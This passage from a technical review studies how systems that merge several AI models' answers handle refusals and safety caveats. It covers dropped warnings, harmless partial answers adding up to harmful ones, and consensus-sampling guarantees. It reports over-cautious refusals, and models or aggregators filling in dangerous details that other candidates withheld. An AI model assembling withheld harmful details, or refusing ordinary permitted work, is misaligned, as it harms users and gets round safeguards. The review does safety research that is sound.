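A warning that only one response contains would normally disappear under both settings. The grouping step can also remove a more common warning, because its instructions treat "might be completed" and "will be finished" as different claims. If two of five responses state that ibuprofen may cause bleeding and two state that it does, neither version reaches three, and the warning could disappear although four responses gave it. Grouping can also preserve a rare warning. The instructions treat two passages as equivalent if one only adds detail to the other, and the system keeps the longer one, so a warning inside a longer passage could survive with the support of responses that never mentioned it.

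In biographies by Qwen2.5-72B, raising the threshold from two responses to three reduced false claims from 7.0 to 3.5 per biography, but also reduced true ones from 20.8 to 17.5. ConGrs handles uncertainty by deleting claims, so the reader gets a shorter, more reliable text with no indication of where the responses disagreed.

In the last step, the model returns "Abstain" if the remaining text is only a fragment or already expresses a lack of knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on questions with false premises and on requests for scientific references supporting incorrect claims. The right response was to decline, so lower figures in the table are better. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini write a consensus from the same five responses and allowed it to abstain if the responses differed too much.

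| Share of questions answered | False premises, Qwen | False premises, Llama | References, Qwen | References, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 25% | 62% | 76% | 28% |
| Consensus written by GPT-4o mini | 33% | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| ConGrs, two of five | 14% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| ConGrs, three of five | 11% | 27% | 11% | 8% |

Ordinary fusion answered more of the false-premise questions than the average candidate did, so it must have replaced some candidates' refusals with answers. But when merging Qwen's responses to the requests for references, it declined far more often than the average candidate. ConGrs declined more often than the average candidate in all four columns. The candidates declined because no true answer existed, so these results may not carry over to refusals on grounds of harm.

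"Abstain" is also a poor replacement for a well-explained refusal. If the candidates cite the lack of any known meeting between two historical figures, a reader who sees only "Abstain" doesn't learn that the meeting is the problem.

### Warnings in medical systems

No published experiment seems to have counted medical or legal disclaimers before and after several models' answers were merged. The closest medical study, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), audited 14,400 cases across six designs in which a team of agents discusses a case and chooses an answer. In 5.1% of cases, the team overrode a minority that had the correct answer. In one of these cases, a minority agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the synthesized answer followed the two agents that had read them as normal.

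The 5.1% is a share of all cases, including those with no correct minority to override, so the risk to a correct minority is higher. The rate rose from about 4% at the first synthesis to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that need more rounds are probably harder, which may explain part of the increase. Caveats could be easier to lose than minority answers, because a missing warning doesn't create a visible conflict the way a different answer does.

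Some developers insert warnings by rule instead of relying on the aggregator to keep them. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system in which several agents research a case and another writes the answer. Before it drafts a document such as a patient leaflet, the system checks the drugs against the patient's condition. If the leaflet would recommend loperamide for diarrhoea in a patient with a fever, for whom the drug can be dangerous, the system adds a warning or refuses.

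When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied this check to every kind of task, the system's score on a medical benchmark fell by 13.8 points in a sample of 50 cases. It had started refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. They then limited the check to documents such as prescriptions and discharge leaflets. The check also depends on which combinations its developers enter. Their published examples pair NSAIDs with gastrointestinal bleeding but not with blood thinners, so those examples alone would not protect the ibuprofen user.

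A merged answer may be unsafe even if a caveat survives. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which patients press a model to endorse unsafe medical beliefs, found many unsafe answers that mentioned a risk or recommended professional care but still gave the patient a way to go ahead. A merged answer to the ibuprofen question could fail similarly: "Ibuprofen works well for back pain. It can raise the risk of bleeding with a blood thinner, so watch for unusual bruising." This answer keeps the bleeding risk from candidate B but drops the instruction not to take the drug without a doctor's agreement.

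## Can harmless partial answers add up to a harmful one?

An aggregator can make an answer more dangerous by combining content as well as by omitting it. Suppose a harmful task requires four details, and one candidate contains only the first two while another contains only the last two. A safety check applied to each candidate separately could pass both because each is incomplete, but an aggregator that combined them would produce a complete answer. Checking every candidate therefore doesn't establish that the merged answer is safe.

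Fusion can combine harmless partial answers into a harmful one, because developers use it to fill gaps. *LLM-Blender* fused its top candidates to combine their strengths and make up for their weaknesses. A version of the mixture-of-agents prompt in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) includes an instruction for the aggregator to "not simply replicate the given answers". Selection can't cause this problem, because it returns one candidate unchanged.

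Merging responses to fill their gaps works well on harmless material. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, merged relevant parts of several samples and got significantly better answers than by picking one sample. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) merged translations from pools of 5, 10 or 25 candidates, and the results scored as well as the best candidate in the pool. An aggregator that can do this could also fill a gap that a candidate left on purpose.

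Sometimes no candidate withholds anything, and the harm comes only from the combination. If one candidate recommends paracetamol tablets and another recommends a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, a merged answer that recommends both could lead the user to exceed the daily limit.

### A model of disclosure

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. An answer is harmful only if it contains all *m* necessary details. Each of *N* candidates discloses each detail with probability *q*, independently of the other details and the other candidates. One candidate is then complete with probability

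q^m

A detail is missing from the whole pool only if all *N* candidates withhold it, which has probability (1 − q)^N. The pool taken together is therefore complete with probability

(1 − (1 − q)^N)^m

For *q* = 0.5, *m* = 4 and *N* = 5, these probabilities are 6% and 88%. The table gives results for other values of *q*, also with four details and five candidates.

| Chance of disclosing each detail | One candidate is complete | At least one of five is complete | The five together are complete |
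|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 28% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 93% | 99.9% |

A check on individual candidates can detect only the cases in the third column. At q = 0.5, 72% of pools have no complete candidate, so all five candidates would pass. In 84% of those pools, the candidates together still contain all four details.

The difference grows as a task requires more details. With ten necessary details and q = 0.5, one candidate contains all ten 0.1% of the time, and five candidates together do 73% of the time.

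Harmless candidates can add up to a harmful answer only if some of them are partial answers. If every candidate either refused outright or disclosed everything, the pool could contain a complete answer only if one candidate did, and checking each candidate would catch it. Partial answers may become more common as developers train models to give them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes models that, instead of refusing outright, offer cautions, safe alternatives and whatever information is safe to give. In controlled experiments, this approach made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends. Those results cover individual responses and don't show what several would disclose together.

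### Do candidates withhold the same details?

For repeated samples from one model, 88% is probably too high, because the samples are likely to omit the same things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 20 responses per prompt from each of 42 models and found that responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82.

Models also repeat their mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates on four data sets. The errors in two estimates for the same question had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from one model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Because these are numerical errors, the figures are only a rough guide to which details a cautious model withholds.

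A small change to the disclosure model shows how much this matters. Suppose each detail has a 25% chance of being one the model always discloses, a 25% chance of being one it always withholds, and a 50% chance of being one it discloses half the time. A single candidate is still complete 6% of the time, but five together are complete 29% of the time instead of 88%.

A panel of different models seems closer to independent, but different models still share many errors. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

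But a mixed panel can also be worse than one whose models withhold details independently. Suppose one model always withholds details 1 and 2 and discloses the others, while a second model always withholds details 3 and 4. Each discloses half of the details, as in the original example. Neither model ever gives a complete answer, but merging their answers produces one every time. Two developers with different rules about what to withhold could produce such a pair, even if each rule worked perfectly for a model used alone.

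### What the aggregator keeps and adds

The model also assumes that the aggregator uses every detail in the pool, but real aggregators don't. When Wu and colleagues merged three candidates in one step, the result kept nearly every point that all three had made but fewer than half of the points that only one had made.

With three candidates, q = 0.5 and m = 4, the merged answer would be complete about 12% of the time if the rates in that test applied independently to each harmful detail. That is twice the rate for a single candidate, but far below the 59% for an aggregator that kept every detail the candidates gave. In about 6% of all pools, the merged answer would be complete even though no single candidate was. Wu and colleagues' points came from ordinary research questions, so an aggregator might keep harmful details more often or less often than it kept those points.

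The rate would also depend on the aggregator. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), the same kind of system scored 91.15% with its best aggregator and 78.33% with its worst, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which performed well when it answered alone. A developer therefore can't tell from the quality of a model's own answers how thoroughly it will combine candidates.

An aggregator can also supply a detail that every candidate withheld. The best evidence comes from systems that retrieve documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly.

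| Model | No documents | Answer included | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave far more correct answers when a document contained the answer, so their safety training often failed to stop them from passing on its harmful content. On-topic documents without the answer had much less effect. By majority vote of three safety classifiers, responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful with these documents as without any, or less so, and Phi-4's were slightly more harmful.

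Qwen was the exception, with a clearly higher rate of harmful responses. It refused one question when it had no documents, but when given documents on the topic, it responded that they did not contain the answer and then supplied one from its training. Like those documents, partial answers cover the topic but leave out the dangerous part, so an aggregator with Qwen's weakness could fill in a detail that every candidate withheld.

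An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), found that retrieval led models to give unsafe answers to questions they had handled safely without it. According to Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 94.7% of the documents in that study were safe. Their own results suggest that this effect varies by model.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* always puts the answer in a single document, so it does not test whether models assemble an answer from parts. A fifth condition that split the answer across documents would be much closer to fusion.

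### Does the aggregator recognize the result as harmful?

An aggregator that has all the details may still refuse to write them down, and it is more likely to refuse if the harm is explicit. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that models refuse a harmful aim more reliably when it is stated than when they have to infer it.

*SEAM* (2026) found a similar difference in agents that operate a computer. In its tests, agents could recognize the harm in a task only by combining information from different screens. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of cases. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for all the general-purpose models. Five proprietary configurations caused harm in at most 3.6% of cases even without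 that sentence, but three of them kept the rate low partly by leaving harmless tasks undone.

Fusion usually has an advantage here because the aggregator receives the user's request along with the candidates. If the request is openly harmful, the aggregator doesn't have to infer its purpose from the pieces. This advantage disappears if the request is ambiguous and only the combined answer reveals the danger, or if the developer leaves the request out of the aggregator's prompt, as in *Compute as Teacher*.

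In the three-candidate example, merging raised the chance of a complete harmful answer from 6% to 12%. The merged system would be no more likely than a single model to give such an answer if the aggregator recognized and refused slightly less than half of those it would otherwise write. Above that share, the system would be safer than a single model, and below it, more dangerous. The disclosure model alone isn't enough to determine which case is typical.

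### Deliberate and accidental assembly

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that people can deliberately misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. They call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish that task alone. By this definition, a candidate response that leaves out one necessary detail is safe, so every candidate in a pool can be safe even when the pool as a whole contains the complete answer.

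Jones and colleagues study an adversary who has a goal, chooses which models to ask and tries again after a failure. In fusion, by contrast, nobody has to plan how the answers are combined. The user may ask a single question, and the aggregator combines the answers because the developer instructed it to. "Accidental" describes only how the answers are combined, and the user's intentions can still be bad.

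The difference affects who can prevent the harm. When an adversary uses several companies' models, each company may see only a harmless-looking part. In fusion, each candidate model normally receives the whole request and can refuse it. The operator also has every candidate and the merged answer, so it can check the final text before the user receives it.

Splitting a task can also hide harm by accident. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested a system in which a planning model delegates computer tasks to another agent. The planner blocked 15 of 80 tasks when it delegated each as a whole, but only 5 when the settings made it divide them into very small steps. A layered fusion system that gave each model only part of a question could lose refusals in the same way. The common design, in which every model receives the full question, avoids this problem.

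### Proof that it can happen, but no measured rate

Two papers prove mathematically that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models a system as a set of capabilities and rules for which combinations of them make another available. If one agent has capability A, another has B, and a forbidden capability requires both, each agent is safe alone but the pair is not. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that call programs, showing that two agents can each be safe on every input when alone but unsafe together.

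Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on two or more earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but not that harmful ones are.

Harmless partial answers could plausibly combine into a harmful one by accident, but how often this happens is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a count of merged answers that were more harmful than every candidate they came from.

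Chen and colleagues used a system that could test this, in which several analyzers pass their work to a synthesizer, but they scored only the final answers. Comparing their team sizes gives a weak test, since larger teams should give harmful answers more often if details accumulate. With no unsafe member, a team of three agents gave harmful answers to 18.9% of the HarmBench prompts and a team of eight to 23.3%. The difference is seven prompts between single runs, so it could be chance. Even a real increase might only mean that a larger team is more likely to include one analyzer with a complete harmful answer.

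The evidence from research agents, which gather material from many sources and write a report, is mixed. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that the agents' reports were more dangerous than a lone model's answers because they were more detailed and better organized. In *SciHazard* (2026), OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of harmful scientific requests by itself and 45.0% as a research agent, but the harm score of its responses stayed about the same. Neither study tested whether harmless sources added up to a harmful report, because both compared the report with a lone model's answer rather than with the most harmful source that went into it.

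Privacy researchers have studied more directly how harmless pieces add up. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines how an adversary can infer private facts by deliberately combining several agents' answers, none of which reveals those facts alone. Two other privacy tests are not designed to detect this kind of leak. *Leak@k* (2025) draws several responses from a model that is supposed to have forgotten something and scores only the most revealing one, so the score doesn't combine fragments from different responses. *K-Bench* (2026) looks for leaked personal data in each of an agent's output channels, such as its answers and search queries, but explicitly excludes data that can be reconstructed only by combining fragments from several channels.

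## Which merging rules come with a safety guarantee, and what do they cost?

Consensus sampling is a merging rule with a proven limit on how often it returns an unsafe response. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir designed it in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) for harms that nobody can reliably detect by reading the output, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of harm, so it also applies when one model writes a plainly harmful answer and the others refuse.

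The rule is a form of selection, and the price of its guarantee is that it sometimes returns no answer at all.

### How consensus sampling works

The developer supplies *k* models and chooses two numbers. One is *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and the other is *R*, the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. In each round, it does the following:

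1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and has it write a response *y*.
2. It computes the probability that each of the *k* models would write exactly *y*.
3. It takes the mean of the *s* smallest of these probabilities and divides it by the mean of all *k*.
4. It returns *y* with the resulting probability. Otherwise it discards *y* and starts another round.

If all *R* rounds fail, the system abstains. A response is likely to pass step 4 if several models would have written it, and will probably fail if only one would have.

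The limit on risk follows from a short calculation. Let A(y) be the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities and M(y) the mean over all *k* models. A round draws *y* with probability M(y) and then accepts it with probability A(y) / M(y), so the chance that the round returns *y* is

M(y) × A(y) / M(y) = A(y)

A model's risk is the chance that it responds unsafely to the request. The mean of the *s* smallest probabilities for *y* is at most the mean of the probabilities that any *s* models give *y*, including the *s* safest. Summing over all unsafe responses shows that one round returns an unsafe response with probability at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. Over *R* rounds, the total probability is at most *R* times that average.

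The calculation doesn't depend on which responses count as unsafe, so the developer doesn't have to define harm in advance. In the ibuprofen example, the unsafe responses could be those that recommend the drug without a bleeding warning. The same limit applies to needless refusals. The system returns them at most *R* times as often as the *s* models least prone to them do on average, although abstentions also leave users without an answer.

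### An example with three models

Suppose a harmful request goes to one permissive model and two cautious ones, with s = 2. The permissive model gives one harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and the cautious models each give it 0.01. The mean of the two smallest probabilities is 0.01, and the mean of all three is 0.307. A round therefore draws this answer 31% of the time and accepts it in 3.3% of those cases, so the round returns it with probability 0.01.

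The three models give probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 to a particular refusal. The mean of the two smallest is 0.45, and the mean of all three is 0.6. A round draws the refusal 60% of the time and accepts it 75% of the times it is drawn, so it returns the refusal with probability 0.45.

If the remaining probability goes to responses that only one model would write, five rounds produce the refusal 93.3% of the time, an abstention 4.6% of the time and the harmful answer 2.1% of the time. The proven limit on the harmful answer is 5%, and returning a random candidate would give it 31% of the time.

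The choice of *s* matters a great deal, as the chance of each result in a single round shows.

| Models assumed safe | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| s = 2 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| s = 3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

With s = 1, every refusal is blocked because the permissive model assigns it a probability of 0, and the system nearly always abstains. With s = 3, the algorithm always accepts its first draw, so it is no safer than picking a model at random.

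### Abstentions and differently worded refusals

A refusal is a response that a model wrote, and the algorithm draws and tests it like any other. An abstention means only that no response passed the test in *R* rounds. It can happen on a harmless question, and it includes no reason, referral or safer alternative. The developer decides what the user sees instead, which might be an error or a stock message.

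The test compares exact texts, so models that agree in substance but use different words don't count as agreeing. Suppose one cautious model writes "I can't help with that" with probability 0.9, and the other writes "I'm unable to assist with that request" with probability 0.9. If only one model would ever write each sentence, its probabilities under the three models are 0, 0 and 0.9. The mean of the two smallest is 0, so the algorithm never accepts either refusal. With the same harmful answer as before, five rounds end in an abstention 95% of the time, although two of the three models nearly always refuse.

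An experiment on a related method shows how much wording can matter. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, trained two copies of a model to end their replies with a joke, one introducing it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". They then generated text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring each token by the lower of the two models' probabilities. Only 5 of 128 replies kept the joke. When they counted similar continuations as support for each other even if the wording differed, 111 did.

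A developer could treat all refusals as one response. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that grouping different wordings of the same answer strengthens a vote by combining votes that were split among them. For consensus sampling, though, the developer would need the total probability that a model refuses, in any wording, which usually has to be estimated by repeated sampling.

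Overlap is easy to achieve if responses are treated only as refusals or answers, because overlap and agreement are the same thing for a two-way decision, as Kalai and colleagues note. But the guarantee would then cover only the decision to answer, and the text of the answer could still come from the permissive model.

### What the guarantee requires

The developer must be able to compute the probability of any text under every model, including text that another model wrote. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely next tokens. When Narang and colleagues tried their token-by-token rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6 through such services, the rule that takes the lower probability often abstained because the lists of tokens returned for the two versions being combined had none in common. False probabilities from a provider would also undermine the proof.

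Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the probability of their final answer is an average over all possible chains of reasoning, and there are too many to check. A developer could instead compare the reasoning and the answer together, but two models would rarely write the same reasoning.

The guarantee also requires *s* models that are safe on the given request. If a jailbreak makes two of three models comply, the system may comply too when *s* = 2. The limit is useful only when the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. That is reasonable to assume for a hidden message, which an honest model would almost never write by chance, but less so for borderline requests. If the two safest models each comply 20% of the time, five rounds (R = 5) give a limit of 100%. A user who repeats the request also gets a new chance each time.

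Even safe models may have little overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the lowest probability that any of the safe models gives each possible response and adding these up. The result is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same text. Small differences can accumulate in long responses. If one model gives each word of a 50-word answer 10% less probability than another does, it gives the whole answer only about 0.5% as much. They point out that good models adapt to the style of the text so far, which would make overlap fall more slowly as responses get longer.

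When most of the models are safe, overlap limits how often the system abstains. For three models with s = 2 and a safe overlap of at least 0.2, the chance of an abstention after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20. But doubling the rounds also doubles the upper bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on both abstentions and worst-case risk.

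### Tests on images and medical answers

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third produced images with a credit card number hidden in them. With s = 2, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so the test doesn't show how much different models overlap.

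Narang and colleagues tested the algorithm on free text, using copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on good or bad medical advice. They asked panels of four copies for 80 medical answers and allowed up to 20 rounds for each. With s = 1, the system returned 2 answers when one copy was bad, 1 when two were bad and 1 when three were bad. None of them was harmful. With s = 3 and one bad copy, it returned 78 answers, one of which was harmful.

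The 78 answers show that consensus sampling can work on free text, but under very favorable conditions. The three good copies came from the same model and training data and differed only in the random seed. Models from different companies would probably overlap much less. Setting *s* to one when there were three safe models also reduced the number of answers from 78 to 2.

Combining the models at every token avoided most of this loss. One of Narang and colleagues' methods follows a change from the original model only if all four copies changed in the same direction, and otherwise uses the original model's probabilities. It answered all 80 requests in each panel, with 3 or 4 harmful answers, even when three of the four copies were bad. But this result depends on a trustworthy original model, and the method has no proven limit like that of consensus sampling.

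A looser version required support from only three of the four copies. It gave 1 harmful answer out of 80 with one bad copy, 13 with two, and 36 with three. Requiring agreement protects users only when the number of models that share a fault is smaller than the number that must agree.

### Removing abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduced Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns a response. It runs the same *R* rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If every round fails, it shortlists up to *s* responses that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities for each shortlisted response and returns the one with the highest total.

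The new limit on risk is the old one plus (1 − *Z*)^*R* × ρ. *Z* is the chance that a single round accepts anything, so (1 − *Z*)^*R* is the chance that ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained after *R* rounds. ρ is the chance that the fallback then returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as *R* grows. But if overlap is low and *Z* is 0.001, the system still reaches the fallback 98% of the time after 20 rounds, and the proof doesn't guarantee that ρ is small.

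In the example with two differently worded refusals, suppose the permissive model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.95 and the other two still give it 0.01. The refusals have no chance of acceptance, so the harmful answer comes closest to acceptance whenever the algorithm draws it. It also scores higher than the refusals in the final comparison, 0.95 to 0.9. In five rounds, ordinary consensus sampling returns the harmful answer 4.9% of the time and otherwise abstains. Reliable Consensus Sampling returns it whenever any round draws it, about 86% of the time.

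The paper's experiments compared the two methods using simulated unsafe models. Its "safe rate" is the share of requests for which a safe model wrote the returned response, whatever the response contained. The remaining requests either got a response from an unsafe model or ended in an abstention.

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Abstained | Unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Unsafe model |
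|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned far more responses from safe models, but also up to about twice as many from unsafe ones. That could be a good tradeoff for ordinary questions, where abstaining is a real drawback, but it is a bad one for harmful requests, where giving no answer is usually better than returning an unsafe model's answer.

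Reliable Consensus Sampling still needs the models' probabilities. For services that don't provide them, the paper suggests asking each model to score the candidates instead, but reports no test of this version. An unsafe model could give its own response a high score.

### When should a debating panel commit to an answer?

Conformal social choice offers a guarantee about correct answers rather than harmful ones. In *From Debate to Decision* (April 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In every round, each model gave a probability for each option, and the system averaged the three models' probabilities.

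The researchers then used questions with known answers to set a threshold that the correct option's average probability would reach at least 95% of the time, a step called calibration. For a new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

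The remaining options are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 95% of the time, on average over questions like those used for calibration. Across ten sets of questions and four rounds, the actual rate ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%, or from 87.6% to 93.2% with a 90% target. Small shortfalls are normal in samples of this size.

The method also caught many of the panel's confident mistakes. On 4,158 test questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the three models ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. The table shows how often more than one option remained after the last round, which would have sent the question to a person.

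| Subject | Unanimous and wrong | Share sent to a person | Unanimous and correct | Share sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

In law, the method could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so it sent nearly all questions to a person, resolving only 6.2% under a policy of acting as soon as one option remained. A simpler rule, acting only if the top option's average probability was at least 95%, caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors across all subjects and sent 26.8% of the correct answers to a person. Since this threshold caught errors almost as well as the calibrated method, the benefit of calibration is the stated guarantee and the shortlist of options.

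The guarantee applies to a round the developer chooses in advance, but not to stopping as soon as one option remains. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (June 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed a rule that limits the chance of acting on a wrong answer even when the stopping time varies. Their proof assumes that past debates in a similar state are a good guide to the current one, and that a short numerical summary captures nearly all the relevant information. This version of the rule handles only multiple-choice questions.

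Neither method checks for harm. A correct answer to a dangerous question would count as a success, and refusing isn't one of the options. In conformal social choice, if a model's reply contains no readable probabilities, the system assigns equal probability to every option. It would presumably do the same with a refusal, recording it as uncertainty rather than as an objection.

Suppose two models are 95% sure of one option out of ten and the third refuses. The average probability is about 67% for that option and 4% for each of the others. The final-round threshold for mathematics is 26%, so the system would still act. The threshold for law is 0.3%, so the system would send all ten options to a person. The same refusal could therefore stop the system or have no effect, depending on the subject.

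A developer could calibrate a similar method on harmful and harmless requests, with "answer" and "refuse" as the options. But the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples, and people trying to get around safety measures deliberately write requests unlike those examples.

### Guarantees for fused answers

None of these proofs covers an aggregator that writes a new answer from the candidates. Consensus sampling works on free text, but its limit applies only to the exact text that passed the test. An aggregator that then rewrites that text could remove a warning or add a harmful detail.

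Two other methods give guarantees for free text, but against different problems. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses examples annotated for factual accuracy to set a threshold for accepting a model's samples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) train models on separate parts of a data set and have them vote on each token. Their guarantee limits how far someone can steer the output by tampering with the training data. It does not protect against harmful answers that the models would give without tampering.

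Consensus sampling's guarantee could still apply to fused answers if the test were run on the aggregators' finished answers. A developer could give several aggregators the same request and candidate pool and treat them as the *k* models. The proof holds for any fixed prompt, including one that contains candidates. The system would then return an unsafe fused answer at most *R* times as often as the *s* safest aggregators would on average, given the same pool.

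Safety would then depend on enough aggregators remaining safe after reading compliant candidates. The experiments with agent teams and document retrieval give reasons to doubt that they would. The aggregators would also have to write largely the same text, or the system would abstain.

Kalai and colleagues suggest a design that could increase the overlap. Large models would write short hints, and a small model that the developer trusts would use them to write the answer. This design is close to fusion with a trusted aggregator, but they have not tested it.

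## How should the handling of refusals and caveats be specified?

A merging system has a policy on refusals and caveats even if nobody wrote one, because its prompts, filters and error settings produce one by default. To choose the policy deliberately, a developer has to settle six questions:

1. Does the system decide whether to answer before it merges any content, or does the aggregator decide as it writes?
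2. Is a refusal a veto, a vote or a reason to weigh, and does that depend on how severe the harm could be?
3. Does a true and important caveat stay if only one candidate gives it?
4. May the merged answer disclose more than any single candidate did?
5. How do blocked and missing candidates count?
6. Do users learn that the candidates disagreed?

### Before or during fusion

If the aggregator decides whether to answer while writing the merged response, the compliant answers in its prompt may sway the decision. In Yu and colleagues' retrieval experiments, models refused less often when they were given documents. Making the decision in a separate step that receives the request and any refusals, but none of the compliant answers, would avoid that influence.

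Deciding early whether to refuse is less reliable for ambiguous requests, because the danger may appear only in the answers. Partial answers can also combine into a harmful one after the system has decided to answer. A system that decides early therefore still needs to check the merged text.

The order of steps matters for filters too. If a quality filter like the one Khairi and colleagues suggested removes three one-line refusals from a pool of five responses, the aggregator receives two answers and no sign that most of the responses were refusals. A system that counts refusals before filtering can still act on the count.

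### Evidence of danger, or noise?

On one view, a refusal is evidence of danger. Models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, and a refusing candidate may have caught something the others missed, such as the overruled court case in Chen and colleagues' legal test. Needless refusals are also easier for users to notice than missing warnings. A user who is refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets candidate C's advice on ibuprofen doesn't know that a warning is missing.

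The opposing view is that many refusals are noise from over-cautious training. A model that won't explain how to blow up a balloon has reacted to the wording of the request, so its refusal isn't evidence of danger. Harmless requests also far outnumber harmful ones in most products, so even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly needless refusals. If 5% of requests are harmful, and a model refuses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, about 70% of its refusals are needless. A system that refused whenever any model did would also become less useful with each model the developer added.

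Much of this dispute is about numbers: how common harmful requests are, how much more often candidates refuse them, whether candidates make the same mistakes, and how bad each kind of error is.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how these numbers combine. Take the same rates and a pool of five. Before any candidate responds, the odds that the request is harmful are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, which is 8. Each answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which is 2/9. With *k* refusals among the five, the odds are

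(1/19) × 8^k × (2/9)^(5 − k)

| Refusals among five | Chance that the request is harmful | Declining is better if a harmful answer is at least this many times as bad as a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 35,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 970 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 27 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.0006 |

If 5% of requests are harmful, two refusals and three answers lower the chance that a given request is harmful to 3.6%, because the answers outweigh the refusals. Three refusals raise the chance to 57%, but only to 20% if 1% of requests are harmful.

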